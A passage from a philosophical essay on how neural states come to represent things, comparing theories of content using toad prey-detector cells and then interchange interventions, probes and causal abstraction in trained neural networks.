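An obvious method does much worse. The encoder could send 800 of the tosses and let the decoder guess the other 200, getting about half of them wrong. That gives 10 per cent errors, but at a rate of 0.8 bits per toss. It's better to let each bit carry information about several tosses. For example, the encoder can take three tosses at a time and send only the more common result, which the decoder writes down three times. This produces 25 per cent errors at a third of a bit per toss, whereas sending every third toss and guessing the others produces 33 per cent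 at the same rate. To get close to Shannon's limit, coders generally have to handle long runs of tosses together.

That makes the coders more complex, so Martínez adds their complexity as a third quantity to minimize. Shannon's theory treats the coders as black boxes, so Martínez relies on rough guides to their complexity, such as how many adjustable numbers they contain and whether they are linear. A system is efficient if it can't reduce one of the three quantities without increasing another. In the lantern game with equally likely states, the perfect codes use 1 bit a night and make no errors, while the arrangement that ignores the lanterns uses no bits and is wrong half the time. Both lie on Shannon's curve, so efficiency alone doesn't distinguish a useful code from no communication.

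To protect a signal from noise, an encoder adds redundancy, which is the opposite of compression. If a channel flips each binary digit one time in twenty, the encoder can send every digit three times and the decoder can take the majority. This triples the number of digits sent but cuts errors to fewer than one in a hundred. The decoder then treats 111, 110, 101 and 011 as the same signal. Martínez thinks that vehicles in the brain may be groups of this kind, in which small disturbances don't change how the system treats a state. A logic gate groups 4.8 and 5.1 volts together in much the same way.

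### Which states count, and what they represent

Efficiency is stronger evidence of representation than correlation, because almost any physical process produces correlations, but efficient codes are hard to build. Martínez cites work by Palmer and colleagues on ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain. The cells seem to keep the information about the past that helps predict what comes next, and the amount they keep is close to the most that their transmission rate allows. The cells' known response properties didn't fully explain this. Martínez takes the result as evidence that transmitting information about the future is part of the cells' function.

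He explains the interest in linear decoders similarly. Later visual areas can't add information about a picture, but they can make that information readable by a simpler decoder. If a signal is easy to decode, that is some evidence that the system has formatted it for a simple decoder. But an inefficient signal could still represent something. Revere would understand a sexton who hung seven lanterns for land and twelve for sea, even though the extra lanterns would waste oil.

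Efficiency also depends on how we measure distortion. If we could choose any measure, any system could count as efficient, because we could choose one that gives a perfect score to whatever the system outputs. This is the triviality objection again, applied to measures instead of mappings. Martínez sees the problem and thinks the measure has to come from the system's biological goals. His account is therefore related to theories that ground content in selected functions.

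His account is less useful for determining what a state represents. The limit of 0.53 bits is the same whether the source is a coin or the route of an army. The distortion measure narrows the content, because it determines which differences matter, but it doesn't distinguish between things that always vary together. Suppose the British always light fires inland before coming by land, and never before coming by sea. A code for the fires would then have the same rate and distortion as a code for the route. To say that the lanterns represent the route, we have to add that the outcome of the defence depends on where the army goes and not on the fires.

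### Does an encoding only borrow its content?

Mark Bickhard objects to any account that makes encoding the basis of representation. His main example in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* is Morse code. Three dots represent the letter S only because someone has made them stand in for it, so they get their content from the letter. A code can get its content from another code, but this chain has to end somewhere. At the lowest level there is no other code to supply the content, so we can only say that "X" represents whatever "X" represents, which gives it no content.

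Bickhard argues that correlations, which exist everywhere, don't help explain how a system represents something. An observer who notices that a state of the system correlates with something outside it can use that state as a code. But the observer must already be able to represent the outside thing, and the system itself may represent neither that thing nor the correlation.

Lewis's original game is open to this objection because the sexton and Revere can already think about land and sea, so the lanterns' meaning can come from their thoughts. In Skyrms's version, the players may have no thoughts. The receiver acts on the signal without translating it into another representation, so there is no further code whose content we have to explain, which seems to stop the regress.

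Bickhard considers similar replies and rejects them. He thinks an observer can learn which correlation matters from how a system uses a state, or from the history of selection behind that use, but that neither gives the system any knowledge of what the state correlates with. His demand that the system have this knowledge is too strong. If a state had content only when the system already knew what the state stood for, no state could be the first to have content under any theory.

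Bickhard's own theory doesn't require that at the lowest level. In *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, he describes a part of a system that interacts with its surroundings and ends in state A or state B. If the system has a certain goal, A leads it to try one strategy and B another. State A then carries the implicit claim that the surroundings suit the first strategy. The claim may be false, and the system itself can detect this when the strategy fails to reach the goal.

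This is very close to a receiver that acts on a signal, but the important difference is that Bickhard requires a failure to be available to the system. In the version with natural selection, a receiver that guards the wrong place may die, and only the next generation's rules reflect the mistake. A receiver that learns comes closer to meeting Bickhard's requirement, because a payoff changes its later behaviour. The boxes of tickets only partly qualify, since failure leaves them unchanged. If players also removed a ticket after each failure, their own mistakes would change what they did next.

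Even then, a failure doesn't show what went wrong. Guards who lose the road may have received a false signal or fallen asleep. Bickhard's account also gives the lanterns less content than we normally do. One lantern would mean something like "guarding the road will work tonight", which doesn't mention the British. A receiver that merely acts can therefore avoid the regress, but its actions alone don't give it the thought that an army is on the road. In the model, that part of the content comes from whoever labelled the states "land" and "sea".

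## The toad's prey signal: rival accounts of content compared

Whoever builds a signalling model decides what the states of the world are, but nobody does this for a toad. When something small crawls past, certain cells in the toad's brain fire, and the toad turns and snaps. The firing might mean that there is prey nearby, or food, or only a small moving thing. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using frogs. In *Situated Neural Representations*, Piccinini (2022) lists three contents they have proposed for the frog's signal: "fly", "something small, dark, and moving" and "food". He adds that even theorists who largely agree about what determines content disagree about which of these is right. Toads make a good test case because one laboratory has studied their prey-catching from the shapes that attract them to the cells that drive the tongue.

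### What makes a toad snap

*Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* summarises work that Ewert and his colleagues began in the early 1960s. They moved a piece of black card around a toad at constant speed, against a white background, and counted how often the toad turned towards it in a minute.

A thin stripe that moves lengthwise, as a worm does, attracts toads, and up to a limit a longer stripe attracts them more. If the same stripe moves at right angles to its length, toads hardly ever try to catch it. The laboratory calls these two stimuli "worm" and "anti-worm". Small squares also attract toads, but large ones make them crouch or jump away. The response to a stripe depends on its orientation relative to its movement, so a horizontal stripe that moves straight up is an anti-worm. The preference suits hunting beetles, woodlice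 and millipedes as well as worms. Young toads have it when they start to live on land, before they have caught anything.

No type of retinal cell shares the toads' preference for worms over anti-worms, but T5.2 cells do. These cells are in the optic tectum, a midbrain region that contains a map of the visual field. Some of their input excites them, while input from the pretectal thalamus inhibits them when an object extends across its direction of movement. The table shows the results of recording from T5.2 cells in toads that could move freely.

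| Situation | T5.2 cell | Toad |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe moves lengthwise | Strong burst | Turns or snaps |
| Same stripe moves at right angles to its length | One or two spikes | Stays still |
| Stripe moves lengthwise past an inattentive toad | Weak firing | Does nothing |
| Stripe moves at right angles to its length, after damage to the pretectal thalamus | Very strong burst | Turns towards it |

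Electrically stimulating the tectum near these cells made toads turn or snap with no prey in sight. Axons from the cells run towards the motor neurons that control the jaw and tongue. In Baker and colleagues' terms, these findings are good evidence that the toad uses the signal. Chang and Tsao's recordings couldn't provide such evidence for face cells.

Ewert prefers the name "prey detectors" to "worm detectors" because the cells also respond to other shapes and their output measures how well an object fits the category of prey. But he defines that category by what toads try to catch, which includes cardboard. The name therefore doesn't settle what the cells represent, and Egan would call it a gloss.

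Toads also make mistakes outside the laboratory. Wang and Ewert's *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads* mentions leaves moving in the wind and objects floating on water. Suppose a narrow leaf blows lengthwise past a toad, the toad's T5.2 cells fire, and it snaps. Was the signal false?

### Covariation and the function of indicating

Suppose a T5.2 cell has fired 100 times in the wild. On 60 of those occasions there was prey in front of the toad, on 30 there was a leaf that looked like prey, and on 10 there was nothing and the cell fired at random. If a signal represents whatever it correlates with most closely, this one represents a small thing moving lengthwise, which was there 90 times. The 30 firings caused by leaves are then true, and only the 10 random ones are false.

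That result is odd if the signal's content is supposed to explain why the toad went hungry on those thirty occasions. A defender of covariation can reply that the signal was correct and only the snap failed. This reply is consistent, but the defender then has to give up the usual link between false information and unsuccessful action.

Dretske's later work restores the link by adding a function. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it keeps that function even when it fails to perform it. A fuel gauge gets its function from its designers. In an animal, the function has to come from the history through which the state came to control some behaviour. Philosophers call theories that base content on biological functions teleosemantic. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, classes Dretske among those who tie content to whatever explains successful behaviour.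 On that reading, T5.2 cells came to control the tongue because their firing went along with prey, so they represent prey, and they misrepresent the leaf as prey.

If "indicating" prey means never firing without it, the cells have never indicated prey, because leaves have always made them fire too. Piccinini avoids this difficulty by using the weaker notion of information from his work with Thomson, which only requires the firing to make prey more probable. If one in twenty of the small things that move near a toad is prey, and prey is present for 60 of every 100 firings, then firing makes prey twelve times as likely.

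A harder problem is whether the firing represents prey or a certain shape and movement, since it went along with both. A cell that didn't respond to the shape and movement would have been no help in catching prey, so the same history favoured a state that carried information about both. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both base content on functions with a history, but they give opposite answers.

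### What uses the signal and what sets it off

For Millikan, a signal's content depends on its consumer, the part of the animal that uses it, which here is the snapping mechanism. Millikan asks what condition explains how the snaps prompted by this signal helped the toad's ancestors survive and reproduce. They helped when something nourishing was within reach, not merely something long and thin. So the signal represents food, and it is false when the leaf triggers it. This would be so even if leaves were much more common than beetles, because a toad can live well on one success in ten if snapping takes little effort. The statistical rule that Artiga and Sebastián criticised with their bees and droneflies doesn't allow for this.

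Many other things were true whenever an ancestor ate. The food was prey, it was within reach, and gravity was normal. Millikan can exclude gravity because it was also normal during unsuccessful snaps, so it doesn't explain why others succeeded. She can also exclude artificial categories such as "beetle or Tuesday", which explain nothing. "Prey" and "food" are harder to separate, since either could help explain why snapping was beneficial.

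Paul Pietroski's objection to this approach concerns imaginary animals called kimus, which like the red of the setting sun and climb hills at dusk to see it. This keeps them away from the snorfs, which hunt kimus in the valleys. If content depends on what made a response useful, the state that sends a kimu uphill represents the absence of snorfs, although no living kimu has met a snorf or could recognise one. Pietroski thinks it obviously represents red. Shea replies that our intuitions about kimus are weak evidence, because we probably imagine them consciously enjoying the sunset. The toad is an easier case for Millikan, since toads meet their prey at every successful snap.

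Neander holds that a signal represents what the sensory system was selected to respond to, limited to features the animal can detect. T5.2 cells respond to a small thing moving lengthwise, so on her account that is what they represent, and their signal is true of the leaf. Shea reports one of her reasons, which is that nothing in a frog's detection mechanism has malfunctioned when it snaps at a black speck that isn't a fly. Her account still allows for error, because after damage to the pretectal thalamus the cells fire at an anti-worm. The inhibition that should silence them is missing, and the signal is false.

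Neander's other main argument is that her account fits the science. Researchers ask how toads recognise prey, and they answer by describing shapes and movements. Shea objects that asking this already assumes a difference between what a toad represents and how the toad recognises it. He also thinks that Neander's contents explain failure badly. If a toad moves to a place full of small dark things that aren't edible, it may starve while every signal in its brain is true on her account. Neander could answer that the explanation lies in the place, where the shape no longer goes along with food. That would explain the starvation, but the truth of the toad's signals would then have nothing to do with whether it eats.

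Comparing the toad with fish shows how far apart the two views are. *A dedicated visual pathway for prey detection in larval zebrafish* reports that young zebrafish hunt small moving circles, and that the pretectal influence on their tectum seems to have the opposite sign to the toad's. On Neander's account, the toad's and the fish's signals have different contents. On Millikan's, they may have the same content, with each animal detecting prey by the shape its own prey usually has.

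Shea also argues that Neander needs an extra principle to explain why T5.2 cells represent an object and not a pattern of light, since they are sensitive to things outside the toad only through the light that reaches its eyes. One of Ewert's experiments helps Neander. A square 5 millimetres wide at a distance of 10 centimetres covers about 2.9 degrees of the visual field, and so does a square 10 millimetres wide at 20 centimetres. Cells in the retina are sensitive to this angle, but in freely moving toads, cells in the tectum are sensitive to the real size of the square. So the size of the image alone can't be what the tectal cells represent. But the brain must still get the square's distance from some more complicated pattern of light, and Neander would need to rule out that pattern as the content too.

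### Explaining how the toad gets its meal

Shea agrees with Millikan that content should explain success, but he doesn't require a separate consumer. He starts from an animal's task functions, which are outcomes that it can bring about robustly, from many starting points, and that have been stabilised by natural selection, learning or their contribution to its survival. One of the toad's task functions is catching prey. Shea then looks for a correlation that directly explains how the animal achieves the outcome. T5.2 firing correlates with certain patterns on the retina, but those patterns help the toad to catch prey only because they correlate with prey. The correlation between firing and prey explains the catch directly, so on his account the signal represents prey.

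He also suggests a test, which provides evidence about content but doesn't define it. We change the strength of each correlation and see which change affects the animal's success more. In the example of the 100 firings, suppose the toad catches all the prey it snaps at and so gets 60 meals. If the ten random firings now happen only when a leaf is passing, a small thing moving lengthwise is there every time instead of 90 times, but the toad still gets 60 meals. If twenty of the leaves are instead replaced by beetles, such a thing is still there 90 times, but the toad gets 80 meals. The correlation with prey matters more, even though it's weaker.

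Another of his examples is a rainforest frog that lays its eggs in small pools. Almost all the pools in its habitat are inside pitcher plants, which the frog finds by their look and smell. On some theories, a state represents the property that explains why such features occur together, which here is being a pitcher plant. Shea says the frog represents water, since spawning in a pool outside a plant wouldn't be a failure.

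This still doesn't fully settle what the toad represents. Shea thinks the signal of a fly-catching frog is indeterminate between flying insects, other flying invertebrates and flying things worth eating, so he uses the word "flyish" to cover all three. The toad's signal might similarly be "preyish". He doesn't regard this indeterminacy as a defect, because a simple system has no parts that treat an insect differently from an equally nourishing object of another kind, so nothing in the animal corresponds to the distinction. That seems right for "prey" and "food". His account does separate "prey" from "small moving thing", as it needs to, because signalling at the leaf is an error if the signal means "prey" but not if it means "small moving thing".

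Christopher Peacocke raised a different objection to theories of this kind. Suppose that an animal always represents a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, runs faster as a result, and so survives more often. If usefulness determines content, the useful mistake becomes a correct representation of 30 feet. Shea replies that we have no reason to expect such cases in simple systems. If the state's only effect is to set the animal's speed, and that speed suits a predator at 30 feet, it is hard to see why anyone would say that the state represents 20 feet.

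### Maps and simulations

Besides correlation, Shea allows a state to get its content from a structural correspondence, as a map does, if the animal exploits that correspondence. His example is the rat's hippocampus, where cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, and rats use these links to plan routes.

Other philosophers regard map-like states as the clearest cases of representation. In *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, Gładziejewski (2015) proposes that a part of a mechanism represents something if it resembles that thing in structure, guides action, can be used when the thing is absent, and belongs to a system that can detect its own errors. He presents these four conditions as sufficient for representation but doesn't claim that they are necessary. He later developed the approach with Marcin Miłkowski.

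A single T5.2 cell has no internal arrangement that could resemble a beetle. William Ramsey argued that detectors of this kind are only reliable links in a causal chain and that calling them representations explains nothing. The tectum as a whole fits the conditions better, because neighbouring places in front of the toad correspond to neighbouring places in the tectum, and this map guides turning and snapping. A toad may snap at a place from which prey has just disappeared, so the activity can briefly outlast its cause. This is still much more limited than a rat's ability to plan a route to somewhere it can't see.

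The evidence for error detection is weaker. If researchers show a toad the same dummy again and again, it stops responding, but it may still snap at a dummy with different markings. Wang and Ewert suggest that this habituation may stop toads from repeatedly approaching leaves. But a toad could get used to a dummy just from seeing it repeatedly, without registering that the dummy isn't food.

On this view, the tectal map may represent where things are, but the four conditions give no reason to say that it represents them as prey. In *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, Lee and Calder (2023) stress that there may be kinds of representation other than the structural kind (the "S" in the title), so the toad's signal could still be one of those. They divide the objections to structural accounts into five types. The first three, which they call "a priori", "function"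 and "content", are doubts about whether states that meet the conditions represent anything. The other two, "best theory" and "interpretation", are doubts about whether our best theories in cognitive science include such states.

The main difficulty for a resemblance account of the toad is settling what the signal represents, because the arrangement of cells in the tectum resembles the layout of the retina at least as closely as the layout of the ground. The best reply uses the condition about guiding action. A turn of 40 degrees succeeds if the beetle is 40 degrees away, and the toad never has to reach for a place on its own retina. That reply relies on what makes a turn successful, so resemblance alone doesn't determine the content.

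Piccinini combines resemblance with function. On his account, a neural representation is a state of a simulation, which is an internal model that changes roughly as its target does. The nervous system uses the model to guide behaviour and updates it with information from the body, the environment and its own motor commands. The state's content is the information it has the function of carrying. He defines a function as a stable contribution to an organism's goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Information about prey helps a toad to survive, so the signal probably represents prey or food, and it is false when the leaf triggers it.

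However, the T5.2 signal may not belong to a simulation. A toad turns towards its prey, approaches it, fixes it with both eyes and snaps, and each step could depend on what the toad sees at that moment. Even if there is a simulation, information about shape also contributes to survival, through information about prey. Piccinini aims only for content that is determinate enough for the animal's purposes. He could also adopt Shea's preference for the correlation that explains success most directly, which favours prey over shape.

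### What the motor circuits can decode

The encoding and decoding account starts from the toad's circuits. The encoding e takes whatever is in front of the toad to a pattern of firing across its T5.2 cells, and the decoding d takes that pattern to an act, such as a snap at a certain place. Electrical stimulation provides direct evidence about d. Ewert reports that stimulating different points in the tectum makes toads turn or snap in different directions, in line with the tectum's map. If current at one point produces a turn of 40 degrees to the left, the later circuits decode firing at that point as a turn of 40 degrees to the left, whatever caused the firing.

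These mappings seem to allow errors about location. When a black stripe moves lengthwise across a white background, toads snap at its front end. When a white stripe moves across a black background, they snap at its back end and usually miss. Ewert traces this to a response that occurs where light changes to dark, which is at the front of a moving black stripe and the back of a moving white one. For the white stripe, the encoding places the target too far back, and the decoding sends the tongue there.

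The account is less successful at specifying what is at that place. Heemskerk's constraint ties content to what later circuits can decode, and the toad's motor circuits receive the same firing whether the toad sees a beetle or a leaf that looks like one. This seems to favour Neander's answer, "a small thing moving lengthwise", but the motor circuits may not be able to decode that much either. If a square and a rather short stripe produce the same firing, later circuits can't tell whether the object was elongated. They can tell only whether the firing is strong enough for a snap. The content would then be "something that makes me snap is there", which is true of every leaf the toad snaps at.

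The agreement condition shows why. The abstract function F now takes each object to the act that suits it, and there are at least three candidates for F:

| Object | What the toad does | F₁: snap at small things moving lengthwise | F₂: snap only at prey | F₃: do whatever toads do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle | Snaps | Snap | Snap | Snap |
| Leaf moving lengthwise | Snaps | Snap | Stay still | Snap |
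| Anti-worm, after pretectal damage | Snaps | Stay still | Stay still | Snap |

F₁ gives the same verdicts as Neander's account, and F₂ the same as Millikan's. F₃ fits the toad's behaviour perfectly, but under F₃ the signal can never be wrong. If we always chose the best fit, we would choose F₃, just as the decoding d* made the stuck fuel gauge's reading correct. To prefer F₂, we have to say that the snap is for catching prey, which is a claim about function.

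We could try to derive the signal's content from the act it triggers, without appealing to a function. If the signal is a command, "snap there", its content is quite determinate, but the toad obeys it whenever its tongue goes to that place, even if a leaf is there. If we instead follow Bickhard and read the signal as an implicit claim that snapping there will work, the leaf makes the claim false, but only because "work" means "get food".

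Two groups of unusual toads make the need for a function clearer. Ewert describes toads that learned to associate food with a human hand, stopped being selective about shape, and began to treat large moving objects, such as the hand, as prey. Toads with damage to the pretectal thalamus behave very similarly. *Activation of the hypothalamic feeding centre upon visual prey detection*, a study of zebrafish, also notes that they try to catch larger things that they would normally avoid. Suppose that one toad from each group snaps at a moving hand, and that the encodings and decodings in their brains are now the same. It's natural to say that the trained toad has learned a new sign of food, while the damaged toad has made a mistake. The present mappings don't distinguish the two cases, but Shea's account does, because food rewarded the trained toad's new response and only an injury produced the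 other's.

Decoding still limits what a function can contribute to content. Suppose the toad's ancestors ate mostly beetles in spring and mostly worms in summer. If the T5.2 cells and the circuits after them respond the same way to beetles and worms, no state of those cells can represent a beetle as opposed to a worm. This suggests a weaker reading of Heemskerk's constraint, on which it limits how finely an animal's states can divide up the world but does not require the animal to tell prey from everything that looks like prey. If it did require this, anything that reliably fooled the toad would become part of the content, and no lookalike could make the signal false.

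### A toad with no past

If function has to come from history, two identical animals can differ in what their states represent. The usual example is Swampman, an exact duplicate of a human being that appears by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Suppose a duplicate toad appears the same way. Its T5.2 cells fire when a leaf blows past, and it snaps. But it has no ancestors, and neither selection nor learning has shaped its brain. For Millikan and Neander, and for Dretske if functions need a history, its signal has no content and so can't be false.

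Covariation, structural resemblance and decoding on its own don't have this consequence. The swamp toad's cells respond to the same objects, its tectum has the same map, and its motor circuits read the map in the same way. These accounts can apply to it immediately, as long as they don't rely on a historical function to explain error.

Shea accepts that a simple swamp creature has no content at first, and he argues for this with two imaginary machines. Catcher reaches out and catches moving objects. Misser reaches slightly to one side, so that objects bounce off the edge of its hand. Both appeared by chance, and both behave very reliably. If reliability were enough for success, a catch would be a success for Catcher and a failure for Misser. Now suppose an accident changes Catcher so that it behaves exactly like Misser. It should be possible to say that Catcher has begun to make mistakes,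 but if success is whatever a machine reliably does now, it has started to succeed at something else.

The example also weakens what the decoding account can say about a target's location. If a toad's tongue always landed a centimetre to the left of its target, the signal could be wrong about where the target is, or the signal could be right and the toad could be aiming to the left. The toad's response to the white stripe looks like a clear error only because we assume that toads snap to hit things.

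A history supplies that assumption, and on Shea's account the history can be short. A swamp creature starts to acquire task functions once it has had some feedback from its surroundings, so after a few meals the swamp toad's snaps at leaves could count as failures. Shea limits his claim to simple systems and leaves open the possibility that a human duplicate would have conscious thoughts with content from the start.

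Other defenders of history answer differently. Millikan argues that Swampman isn't human, because species are groups with a shared descent, so we have no reason to expect that what is true of humans is true of him. Shea points out that Swampman would still fall off a cliff as humans do, so Millikan needs to explain why content is different from falling. David Papineau argues that science has shown that history unifies our everyday idea of content, and that we would use a different idea if swamp creatures were common. Shea thinks he should add that the alternatives explain less. Selection and learning tend to occur together with reliable behaviour and useful internal signals, which is why explanations in terms of content work well.

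Shea also says that, in simple systems without a history, nothing makes some outcomes successes and others failures. Piccinini's notion of function challenges this. A swamp toad needs food as much as any other toad, so catching a beetle contributes to its survival and catching a leaf doesn't. That standard depends on what the toad needs now. It wouldn't help with Catcher and Misser, which have no survival to protect, but it does seem to apply to organisms. Shea rejects accounts based on future benefits because he thinks past benefits explain why an animal has the signal.

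Piccinini's account may not give content to the swamp toad's prey signal in its first minute. He requires a contribution to be stable, and he holds that animals shape their representations through feedback from their surroundings, which the toad hasn't yet had. He also allows a part to have a function because other parts of the same type can perform it. That would help if the swamp toad's T5.2 cells count as the same type as an ordinary toad's. He could grant this if types depend on present structure, but not if they depend on descent.

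The table sets out what each account implies about the toad's T5.2 signal.

| Account | What the signal represents | When it is false | Does it need a history of selection or learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariation | A small thing moving lengthwise | When nothing like that is there | No |
| Dretske | Prey, on Shea's reading | When it fires without prey | Yes |
| Millikan | Food or prey within reach | When snapping can't bring food | Yes |
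| Neander | A small thing moving lengthwise | When the cells fire at something else, as after pretectal damage | Yes |
| Shea | Something "preyish" at a certain place | When there is nothing of the kind there | Yes, but it can be short |
| Structural resemblance (Gładziejewski) | Perhaps where things are, but not that they are prey | When the map doesn't match the surroundings | Not in its four conditions |
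| Piccinini | Prey or food, if the signal belongs to a simulation | When it fires without prey | Not of selection, but perhaps of feedback |
| Encoding and decoding alone | Something that makes the toad snap at a certain place | Never, unless a function is added | No |

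## A trained neural network that compares pairs of objects

A researcher can't set each cell in a toad's brain to a chosen firing rate, but can do the equivalent in an artificial neural network. Such a network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit outputs a number, its activation, which depends on a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before. The weights start random, and a training program adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. After training, a researcher can read every activation, replace any of them, and run the rest of the network with the new values.

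*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses networks trained on a task that psychologists had used to study abstract thought in children and animals. The input is four objects in two pairs. The correct answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. For example, the answer is yes for (a, a, b, b) and (a, b, c, d), but no for (a, a, b, c). Chimpanzees have succeeded at a version of this task, but pigeons haven't.

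A simple algorithm solves the task. The variable B1 records whether the first pair matches, B2 records whether the second does, and the answer is yes if B1 and B2 have the same value. A network might also give correct answers in another way, such as by memorising its training examples. But if it uses this algorithm, one of its internal states should function as B2, and it would be natural to say that this state represents whether the second pair matches.

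### Swapping a state between two runs

To find such a state, researchers use an interchange intervention, which puts a state from one run of the network into another.

1. Run the network on (a, a, b, c). Only the first pair matches, so the answer is no.
2. Run it on (d, e, f, f). Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again no. Record the state that is supposed to play the part of B2.
3. Run the network on (a, a, b, c) again, but replace that state with the recorded one.
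4. Compare the new answer with the algorithm's. B1 still has the value "match", and B2 now has it too, so the answer should be yes.

The yes can't be a copy of the second run's answer, because both runs gave no.

Geiger and colleagues also build a small network by hand. In a simplified version, each of the four objects, x₁ to x₄, is either 1 or 0. Four units compute h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃). The sum h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. The output is the absolute difference between the two sums, so it is 0 (yes) if both pairs match or neither does, and 1 (no) if only one pair matches.

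| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 (no) |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 (no) |
| (1, 1, 1, 0), with h₃ and h₄ from the other run | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 (yes) |

In this network, h₃ and h₄ together are the vehicle for B2. Trained networks rarely have a separate group of units for each variable. In an earlier study of a network trained on the task, Geiger and other colleagues couldn't find separate groups for B1 and B2.

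Suppose a network has two units, u = p + q and v = p − q, where p is 1 if the first pair matches and q is 1 if the second pair does, and both are otherwise 0. For (a, a, b, c), u and v are both 1. For (d, e, f, f), u is 1 and v is −1. If a researcher copies only v from the second run into the first, the network continues as if it had received (d, e, f, f), and the answer stays no. To change only q, the researcher has to recover p = (u + v)/2 and q = (u − v)/2, set q to 1, and convert back to u and v. This gives u = 2 and v = 0, the state for (a, a, b, b), and the answer becomes yes.

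This conversion is an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. It is linear because it only multiplies activations by fixed numbers and adds them up. A linear alignment map was enough to reveal the algorithm in the network from the earlier study.

The general condition is called causal abstraction. An algorithm A is a causal abstraction of a network N if there are a map τ from the network's states to the algorithm's and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that

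τ(Run(N after i)) = Run(A after ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, changing the network, letting it run and decoding the result must give the same values as making the matching change to the algorithm on paper. The agreement condition compares only ordinary runs, whereas causal abstraction also compares runs in which someone has changed a state partway through.

Researchers score an alignment map by its interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. A score of 50 per cent may mean nothing, because swaps that had no effect on the network's answer would get that score if half of them left the algorithm's answer unchanged. Researchers usually train a map on some swaps and score it on others.

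### Probes and Harding's criteria

An older method uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the network's internal states. It works like the classifiers neuroscientists fit to brain scans.

A successful probe shows that the states carry information about the property. Its average loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit, gives a lower bound on the amount. If half the pairs match, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given pair matches, so an average loss of 0.2 bits means the states carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether it does.

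But a probe can succeed by reading information that the network ignores, such as the activation of a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. Swapping that activation between runs would never change an answer. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the probe is evidence about what information the activation carries, and the swap is evidence about whether the network uses it.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that the states at a chosen point in a language-processing network represent a property. Harding wanted to make such claims testable, and calls the layers before that point the encoder and the layers after it the decoder.

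1. Information: the states carry information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: it must be possible, at least in principle, for a state to misrepresent the property.

A successful probe satisfies the first criterion. To test the second, Harding would remove the information from a state without changing anything else about it, and see whether the network's answers get worse. No one knows how the later layers decode the information, so she requires the intervention to remove it for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. She suggests that such a probe should be linear and no larger than it needs to be, but evidence about a particular network can override either limit.

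An interchange intervention gives more specific evidence than erasure that the network uses a state, because it tests whether the answer changes in the way the algorithm predicts. Erasing a state might make answers worse simply by damaging the network.

Decoders that produce sentences have to meet the same criteria. If a researcher trained one to produce sentences such as "the second pair matches" from the network's state, and it succeeded with new inputs, this would be evidence that the state contains information about which pairs match. To show that the network uses this information, the researcher would still have to change the state and check whether the network's answer changes accordingly. A large language model used as the decoder might also produce a plausible sentence based on its own training rather than the network's state, much as a decoder limited to natural images always produces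 a natural image.

### When a state counts as wrong

Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. In one imagined example, a language model wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model has represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we need to know what it means for the model to represent a word as a verb when it isn't one.

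The network that compares pairs can fail in a similar way. Suppose it gets almost everything right but treats a crescent and a half-moon as matching. Given two stars followed by a crescent and a half-moon, it wrongly answers yes. Geiger and colleagues find it natural to say that the network misrepresents the second pair as matching, and that this helps explain the error.

But they also raise the problem that we could replace B2 with a variable B2* that has the value "match" when the objects match or when one is a crescent and the other a half-moon. The algorithm with B2* fits the network perfectly, and the state is true under it. The same problem arose for the stuck fuel gauge with the decoding d*, and for the toad with the function "do whatever toads do".

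Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for preferring B2 anyway. The network may belong to a larger system that treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it, and simpler algorithms may generally lead to better predictions. The second reason is weaker, because here the more complicated algorithm predicts the network's answers better.

Harding's approach avoids part of the problem by taking the task as given. The task comes with a measure of how good each answer is, and by that measure "yes" is wrong for the stars and moons. An interchange intervention can then help find which part of the network is at fault. The researcher can replace the state for the second pair with one from a run in which the second pair clearly didn't match. If the answer changes to "no", the later layers are working properly and the error was already in the state. If the answer stays "yes", the fault may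 lie in the later layers.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's task-dependent criteria make claims about representation less general and so less useful for explanation. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. A correct state can indeed lead to a wrong answer if the later layers fail. But without any standard of error, nothing favours B2 over B2*, so the network's mistakes would become part of what its states represent.

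### Any algorithm in any network

The two-unit example used an alignment map to find B1 and B2. With a powerful enough map, they might be found in any network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions.

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that they could appear one after another in a list, as all possible sentences could.
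2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one state that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof relies on each state identifying the input that produced it, which lets an alignment map work like a lookup table. For every swap, the map can pair the combined state with activations that lead the network to the answer the algorithm requires. Only countably many combinations can arise from actual inputs, but uncountably many states lead to each answer, so there are enough states to give each combination its own.

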